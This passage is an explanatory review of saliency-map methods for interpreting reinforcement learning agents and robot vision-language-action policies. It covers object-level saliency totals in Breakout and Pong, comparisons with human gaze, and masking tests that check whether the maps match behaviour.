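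In these mazes, shape usually influenced the choice more than colour, and preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. Langosco and colleagues had found that colour mattered more to a maze agent trained to reach a yellow line. Given a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Because both features marked the target in training, only a test that separated them could show which one the agent followed.

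## Pong, Breakout and robot arms: saliency added up by object

Adding up the saliency on each object turns a map into a short list of numbers, such as one for the ball and one for the paddle. Researchers can then compare dozens of agents, or follow one agent through its training, without judging maps by eye. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Charlotte Beylier and four colleagues, does this for Atari games, a custom version of Pong and a simulated human arm. Studies of robot policies from 2026 have used a similar total for the object the robot must handle.

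### From a map to a list of totals

Beylier and colleagues label the pixels of each object automatically, for example by reading the positions of moving objects from the console's memory. In Breakout, the objects are the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the displayed score. Every agent receives the same 50 frames, which come from games played by ten trained and ten untrained agents. Each frame must show all the objects without overlap.

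The main results use layer-wise relevance propagation. The program first divides the network's output among the 512 units of the last hidden layer and keeps the units that account for 90% of it. It then traces each of those units back to the pixels. The total for an object o is

h(o) = (1/N) Σₓ Σₖ Rₖ(x) Σ_{p in o} Rₚ⁽ᵏ⁾(x),

where N is the number of frames, Rₖ(x) is the relevance of unit k to the output in frame x, and Rₚ⁽ᵏ⁾(x) is the share of unit k's relevance that reaches pixel p. Suppose there is one frame and two units, with relevances of 0.7 and 0.3. If the ball's pixels receive 0.6 of the first unit's relevance and 0.2 of the second's, the ball's total is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48.

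Beylier and colleagues repeated their key results with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring. For these methods the formula is simpler:

h(o) = (1/N) Σₓ Σ_{p in o} Sₚ(x),

where Sₚ(x) is the absolute saliency of pixel p after normalisation. However, they differentiated the activations of the last hidden layer instead of the network's output. These totals therefore include whatever that layer detects, whether or not the output layer uses it to choose an action.

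For the Atari and Pong agents, Beylier and colleagues' main method uses a propagation rule that discards negative contributions, which can make a map insensitive to the upper layers. Behavioural tests and agreement between the methods are therefore important for interpreting the totals.

### Bricks in Breakout

Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four algorithms. A2C and PPO are actor-critic methods, which learn a policy directly. DQN and QR-DQN learn Q-values and train repeatedly on past experience stored in a replay buffer.

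Early in training, all the agents' saliency moved from the bricks and the on-screen score to the ball and the paddle, before their performance improved noticeably. Saliency then differed between algorithms. The researchers changed the colour of the bricks to test whether this difference mattered.

| Algorithm | Approximate share on the bricks | Approximate final score | Effect of recolouring the bricks |
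|---|---|---|---|
| A2C and PPO | 20% | 400 | Almost none |
| QR-DQN | 60% | 400 | Nearly the whole score lost |
| DQN | 60% | 200 | Nearly the whole score lost |

QR-DQN scored about as well as A2C and PPO in the ordinary game, so this weakness was not visible in its score. Recolouring the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on any of the agents. This control makes it unlikely that DQN and QR-DQN agents fail whenever the picture changes. The claim that play depends on how the bricks look is also more modest than the claim that agents aim at a tunnel.

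The networks' different outputs complicate the comparison. DQN and QR-DQN output Q-values, which should depend on the bricks because the remaining bricks determine how much reward is still available. A policy can choose a direction from the ball and paddle alone. Some of the gap between 60% and 20% may therefore reflect the difference between estimating a value and choosing an action, as in the separate maps for Enduro.

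Another experiment shows that this cannot be the whole explanation. Beylier and colleagues trained DQN and QR-DQN agents with replay buffers of 100 to 1,000,000 past steps. With larger buffers, the share of saliency on the bricks rose from about 25% to about 60%, although the output was a Q-value in every case. DQN agents with small buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and each buffer size had only three agents. Still, saliency and fragility to recolouring changed together when the researchers changed one part of the training.

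The algorithms differed in all four Atari games. Beylier and colleagues compared the distances between the agents' lists of totals using a statistic that is 0 if the algorithms are indistinguishable and 1 if they are completely separate. It ranged from 0.80 in Pong to 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man. In Breakout, DQN and QR-DQN's emphasis on the bricks also appeared with gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring, although SmoothGrad gave the bricks more weight for A2C and PPO than the other methods did.

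### Object size and edges

Adding up saliency over each object's pixels favours large objects. If every pixel had the same gradient, the bricks would have a far larger total than the ball because they cover more pixels. Gradient maps can also trace edges even when the network is untrained, which raises the totals of objects with long outlines.

Using the same frames for every agent reduces both problems. The bricks then have the same area and edges in every comparison, so a difference between two agents' brick totals must come from their networks, and a change during training must come from the changing weights. The invented example below has 600 brick pixels and 6 ball pixels.

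| Agent | Gradient per brick pixel | Gradient per ball pixel | Brick total | Ball total | Bricks' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 600 | 60 | 91% |
| B | 0.2 | 10 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| C | 1 | 50 | 600 | 300 | 67% |

Agent A is ten times more sensitive to a ball pixel than to a brick pixel, but the bricks hold 91% of the total saliency because they cover far more pixels. That share doesn't mean the bricks matter more than the ball. Comparing A with B is sounder, because it correctly shows that B responds less to the bricks.

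Using fixed frames does not solve the problem seen in agent C. The bricks have the same share in C as in B, but C's response to them is the same as A's. Their share fell only because the ball's total rose. A graph of percentages during training can therefore make the network look less sensitive to the bricks when it has only become more sensitive to something else. Reporting the unscaled totals as well would distinguish the two cases, if the outputs are on comparable scales.

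An earlier study, *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024), divided each object's sum by its number of pixels with non-zero relevance. This average removes most of the advantage of larger objects, but it measures the importance of a typical pixel rather than the whole object.

The later study tested the influence of size by doubling the size of the ball in Pong. The ball's total saliency was substantially higher even in untrained networks, so part of the difference came from the measurement. During training, the paddles' totals fell, whereas they rose slightly in the ordinary game. This may reflect a real change in strategy, but a larger ball also changes the game's difficulty, and Beylier and colleagues say they could not fully separate the two effects.

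The fixed frames come from A2C agents, so some may show positions that a DQN agent seldom reaches. When Beylier and colleagues collected new frames at each measurement, the main Breakout results held, but the ball and brick totals differed at some stages for DQN and QR-DQN. Excluding frames with overlapping objects may also remove important moments, such as the ball striking a paddle.

### What the labels leave out

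Saliency totals usually cover only the labelled objects. When Beylier and colleagues added the background as a category in Pong, it received more than 60% of the saliency from plain gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring. Layer-wise relevance propagation gave most of its relevance to the objects, and the researchers considered this a reason to prefer that method.

That preference is questionable, because an output can be sensitive to empty space, and a method that just redraws visible objects would also put little saliency on the background. The share of saliency on labelled objects measures how well a map matches the labels, rather than how well it matches the network.

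Blurred or scattered saliency can also be counted in the wrong category. In Pong, gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring gave the agent's displayed score more weight than relevance propagation did. Beylier and colleagues suggest that when the paddle is near the top of the screen, some of its saliency spills into the score display.

Relations between objects have no pixels of their own, so a list of each object's total saliency doesn't show which relations an agent uses. A Pong agent might depend on the distance between the ball and its paddle, or on the ball's speed across several frames. The list would show saliency on the ball and the paddle in either case. It would look much the same if the agent used the ball only to predict when the round would end.

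An object's total saliency shows how much of the gradient falls on it, but not whether that saliency is spread evenly or confined to one corner. Mask sparsity measures only how concentrated the gradient is.

Totals also avoid the problem that mask sparsity has with very small objects. In the Starpilot example where sparsity was 0, the object covered 0.5% of the frame and had a gradient of 100, against 1 everywhere else. Its share of the map's total saliency is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.995), or about 33%, which is 67 times its share of the area. The object therefore stands out in the totals, as long as someone has labelled it.

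### A choice between two balls

For a more controlled test of behaviour, Beylier and colleagues built three versions of Pong:

- The single-ball version follows the usual rules.
- The distractor version adds a second ball that brings no reward or penalty.
- In the dual version, the second ball passes through the opponent's paddle. The agent gains a point each time it hits this ball and loses one each time it misses.

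They trained 50 A2C agents on each version. The first ball had the larger total saliency in the distractor version, while the second ball did in the dual version. The same statistic as before separated the two groups of agents almost completely, at 0.97. The second ball was worth nothing in the distractor version but still received some saliency.

In the behavioural test, Beylier and colleagues tested 20 agents from each version in 100 prepared situations where both balls reached the agent's side at the same moment. The balls were farther apart than the length of the paddle, so the agent could hit only one. The agents most often hit the ball with the larger total saliency. Agents from the distractor version sometimes went for the worthless ball.

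The result confirms that the totals match the agents' preferences across whole groups. It is weaker evidence that saliency explains an individual agent's choice, because the rules of each version affect both the totals and the behaviour. A useful further test would be to check whether, among agents trained on the same version, those with a higher total for the second ball hit it more often.

Beylier and colleagues describe the distractor agents' interest in the second ball as an unintended strategy. A simpler explanation is that these agents had trouble telling the balls apart. One ball is white and the other yellow, but the agents receive the picture in greyscale. With the standard conversion, the balls' brightness values are 236 and about 226 on a scale of 0 to 255. This similarity also weakens a control experiment in which the researchers swapped the colours and found the same pattern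 of totals, since the swap hardly changed what the agents saw.

### Buttons that move

The third case is a simulated person whose arm has muscles and joints. In one task, the agent must press the correct button out of several in response to a screen. It receives images and proprioception, information about the body such as joint angles and velocities. It learns to control 26 muscles from reward, using PPO.

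More of the agents' relevance fell on proprioception than on vision. Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agents had memorised where the buttons were. To test this, they trained ten agents with buttons in fixed positions and ten with buttons whose positions shifted randomly by 10 centimetres. The second group had significantly more relevance on the buttons (p = 0.009), a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations.

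This fits the explanation, since an agent cannot memorise the position of a button that keeps moving. But the second group learned the task much less well, averaging −4.5 points against 76.4, so some of the difference in saliency could reflect an earlier stage of learning. When Beylier and colleagues repeated the analysis with plain gradients, the second group again had the higher average saliency, but the statistical test was inconclusive.

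The comparison also changes the training instead of testing the finished agents. Moving the buttons after training agents with fixed ones would show directly whether the agents rely on memory. If they do, their hands should go to the old positions.

### Comparison with human gaze

Another way to reduce many maps to numbers is to compare them with where people look. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained 540 PPO agents on six Atari games. They used the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues because, in their view, gradient maps often highlight regions without relevant objects.

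The human data came from eye-tracking of skilled players, who could play almost frame by frame. Agents reach positions that good players avoid, so Guo and colleagues trained a separate network to predict where a person would look in any frame. They then correlated each agent's map with the predicted gaze.

The average correlation with human gaze was 0.170 for untrained networks and 0.320 for trained ones. Some similarity therefore requires no learning, presumably because both people and untrained networks respond to visible objects. The similarity rose with the game score during training (average correlation 0.813), but many things improve as an agent learns, so this does not establish that the similarity caused the higher scores.

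Similarity to human gaze does not guarantee good decisions either. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the agents' maps were more human-like just before the agents lost a life than in ordinary play. In one Ms. Pac-Man frame, both the agent's map and the predicted human gaze highlighted a nearby ghost, but the agent ran into it. In Montezuma's Revenge, the maps became less human-like before a death. Guo and colleagues suggest that agents in the first two games detected the danger but responded badly, while those in the third failed to detect it. They see such comparisons as a source of hypotheses to test by changing the game.

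An agent's saliency can differ from human gaze without the agent being at fault, because eye-tracking records only where people look, and people can remember things without looking at them. In Breakout, agents trained to give great weight to distant rewards had strong saliency on the number of lives left. Human players rarely look at that number, but they may well know it.

In the same study, five agents trained with different random seeds had very similar maps, with an average correlation of 0.924. Their maps agreed much more closely than the clothing classifiers' gradient maps did in the earlier random-seed experiments. Part of the agreement comes from the method, since blurring leaves empty areas dark for every agent.

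### Turning a robot's movement into one number

The robot policies in the following studies learned by imitating recorded movements, not from reward. They are vision-language-action models, which are first trained on images and text and then learn to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Most use flow matching, in which the network starts with random numbers and refines them step by step into a sequence of actions.

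To get a single number from a continuous action, *STAR* projects u, the average of the actions in the predicted sequence, onto its own fixed direction:

s = u · d,

where d is u divided by its own length. Because d stays fixed, the derivative of s with respect to a pixel is d · ∂u/∂xᵢ, the change in the action along its present direction.

This equals the derivative of the action's length, so the map shows which pixels would make the movement larger or smaller, but not those that would only change its direction. Suppose the action is u = (3, 4), meaning 3 units to the right and 4 forwards, so its direction is d = (0.6, 0.8). Brightening pixel A changes the action at a rate of (2, 1), and brightening pixel B at a rate of (4, −3).

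| Number computed for each pixel | Pixel A | Pixel B |
|---|---|---|
| Change along the action's direction | 2 | 0 |
| Change at right angles to the action | 1 | 5 |
| Root mean square over both components | 1.6 | 3.5 |

Pixel B has the larger effect on where the arm goes, but its saliency in the first row is zero. To explain why a robot moves to one side of an obstacle, a researcher would need the sideways component, just as explaining a choice between two discrete actions requires the difference between their scores.

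*What Visual Representations Do World Action Models Need?* (2026) takes a root mean square over the action outputs, which avoids having to choose a direction. The policies it tests learn from demonstrations to predict both actions and future video, and it measures their sensitivity to visual features instead of pixels. Such a measure would detect pixel B, but it does not show which part of the movement would change.

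### A higher share without more success

*STAR* measures how much of the map lies on the target object by dividing the gradient on the object's pixels by the gradient on the whole image, including the background. Beylier and colleagues usually leave the background out of their totals.

The study compares a trained policy, π0.5, with a modified version. The modification leaves the trained weights unchanged but blends the computations of the later layers with those of earlier ones, which respond more strongly to the target. The target's share of the gradient rose in all five sets of test tasks, but the success rate did not.

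| Change from the standard tasks | Success, original policy | Success, modified policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded instructions | 92.8% | 92.6% |
| Different object appearance | 66.2% | 67.0% |
| Different object positions | 9.2% | 7.2% |
| Different task or target | 6.8% | 18.8% |
| Different surroundings | 65.8% | 65.0% |

The modified policy completed 500 test episodes for each row, so the three small declines could be due to chance. The large gain for different tasks could well come from better use of the target. But in the other four sets, more saliency on the target made little or no difference to success. With objects in new positions, the robot nearly always failed even though the target's share of saliency had increased, so a policy may respond to an object and still move to the wrong place.

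The researchers also covered the target with the image's average colour. This changed the representation at one late layer by 5.6% in the original policy and 8.7% in the modified one. Covering an equal area elsewhere had a smaller effect in both policies. These results support the claim that the modification made the policy more sensitive to the target, although the test measured changes in a hidden layer, not in the robot's movements.

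### Hiding what the map highlights

In *See like a Robot*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested their maps by measuring the robot's success. Their policy extends π0.5 with a second image, called a pointmap, in which every pixel holds the 3D position of the visible surface relative to the robot's gripper. They trained the policy on 50 human demonstrations for each of 24 simulated kitchen tasks.

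They computed the gradient of the predicted gripper motion over the next 25 steps, separately with respect to the colours and the coordinates. In the published example, sensitivity to the coordinates was concentrated on the target object, while sensitivity to the colours was more spread out. Only the patterns of the two maps can be compared, because colour and position have different units.

Lee and colleagues then hid the coordinates of the target and the robot but left the colour image intact. They measured success on eight pick-and-place tasks.

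| Coordinates hidden | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 52.9% |
| Target object and robot | 42.1% |
| Same shape, moved to an irrelevant place | 51.5% |
| Same number of random pixels | 52.5% |

Hiding the relevant coordinates lowered performance by 10.8 percentage points, while hiding the same number of other coordinates lowered it by at most 1.4. The policy therefore uses the coordinates in those regions. The moved shape is the better control, since a network can easily fill in scattered missing pixels from their neighbours.

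π0.5 trained without any coordinates succeeded in 45.2% of attempts at these tasks, so hiding the coordinates of the target and the robot removed the entire benefit of the pointmap. Both were still visible in the colour image, which explains why the policy often succeeded. The outline of the hidden region may also have helped it locate them.

The gradient map highlighted the target, but the test does not distinguish the effect of hiding the target from the effect of hiding the robot's own coordinates. Some or all of the loss could come from hiding the robot's coordinates. Hiding each alone would separate the two effects.

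In *GRAF-VLA*, Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis (2026) used the saliency map itself, without any object labels, to choose which regions to hide. They studied Evo-1, another flow-matching policy. They differentiated the sum of the squared action outputs over all the refinement steps and combined the gradients with the network's attention weights. The program chose new regions to hide each time the robot planned its next movements.

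On 50 simulated tasks, hiding the 10% of image patches that the gradient-based method ranked highest reduced success to 18.8%, compared with 35.4% for a ranking based on attention weights alone and 65.8% for random patches. On a second set of tasks, where the robot had two cameras, hiding the patches that attention alone ranked highest lowered success more, to 41.5%, compared with 59.5% for the gradient-based ranking and 84.5% for random patches. Agrawal and colleagues tuned their own method's settings on similar hiding tests but did not tune the attention method's, so the comparison with random patches is more reliable than the comparison with attention.

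The saliency maps from Agrawal and colleagues often highlighted corners of the image that had nothing to do with the task. They attribute this to a known tendency of vision transformers to store information about the whole scene in patches with little content of their own. If they are right, the policy does depend on those patches, but adding up saliency over the target object would treat the saliency in the corners as misplaced. Hiding only the corners would test the explanation.
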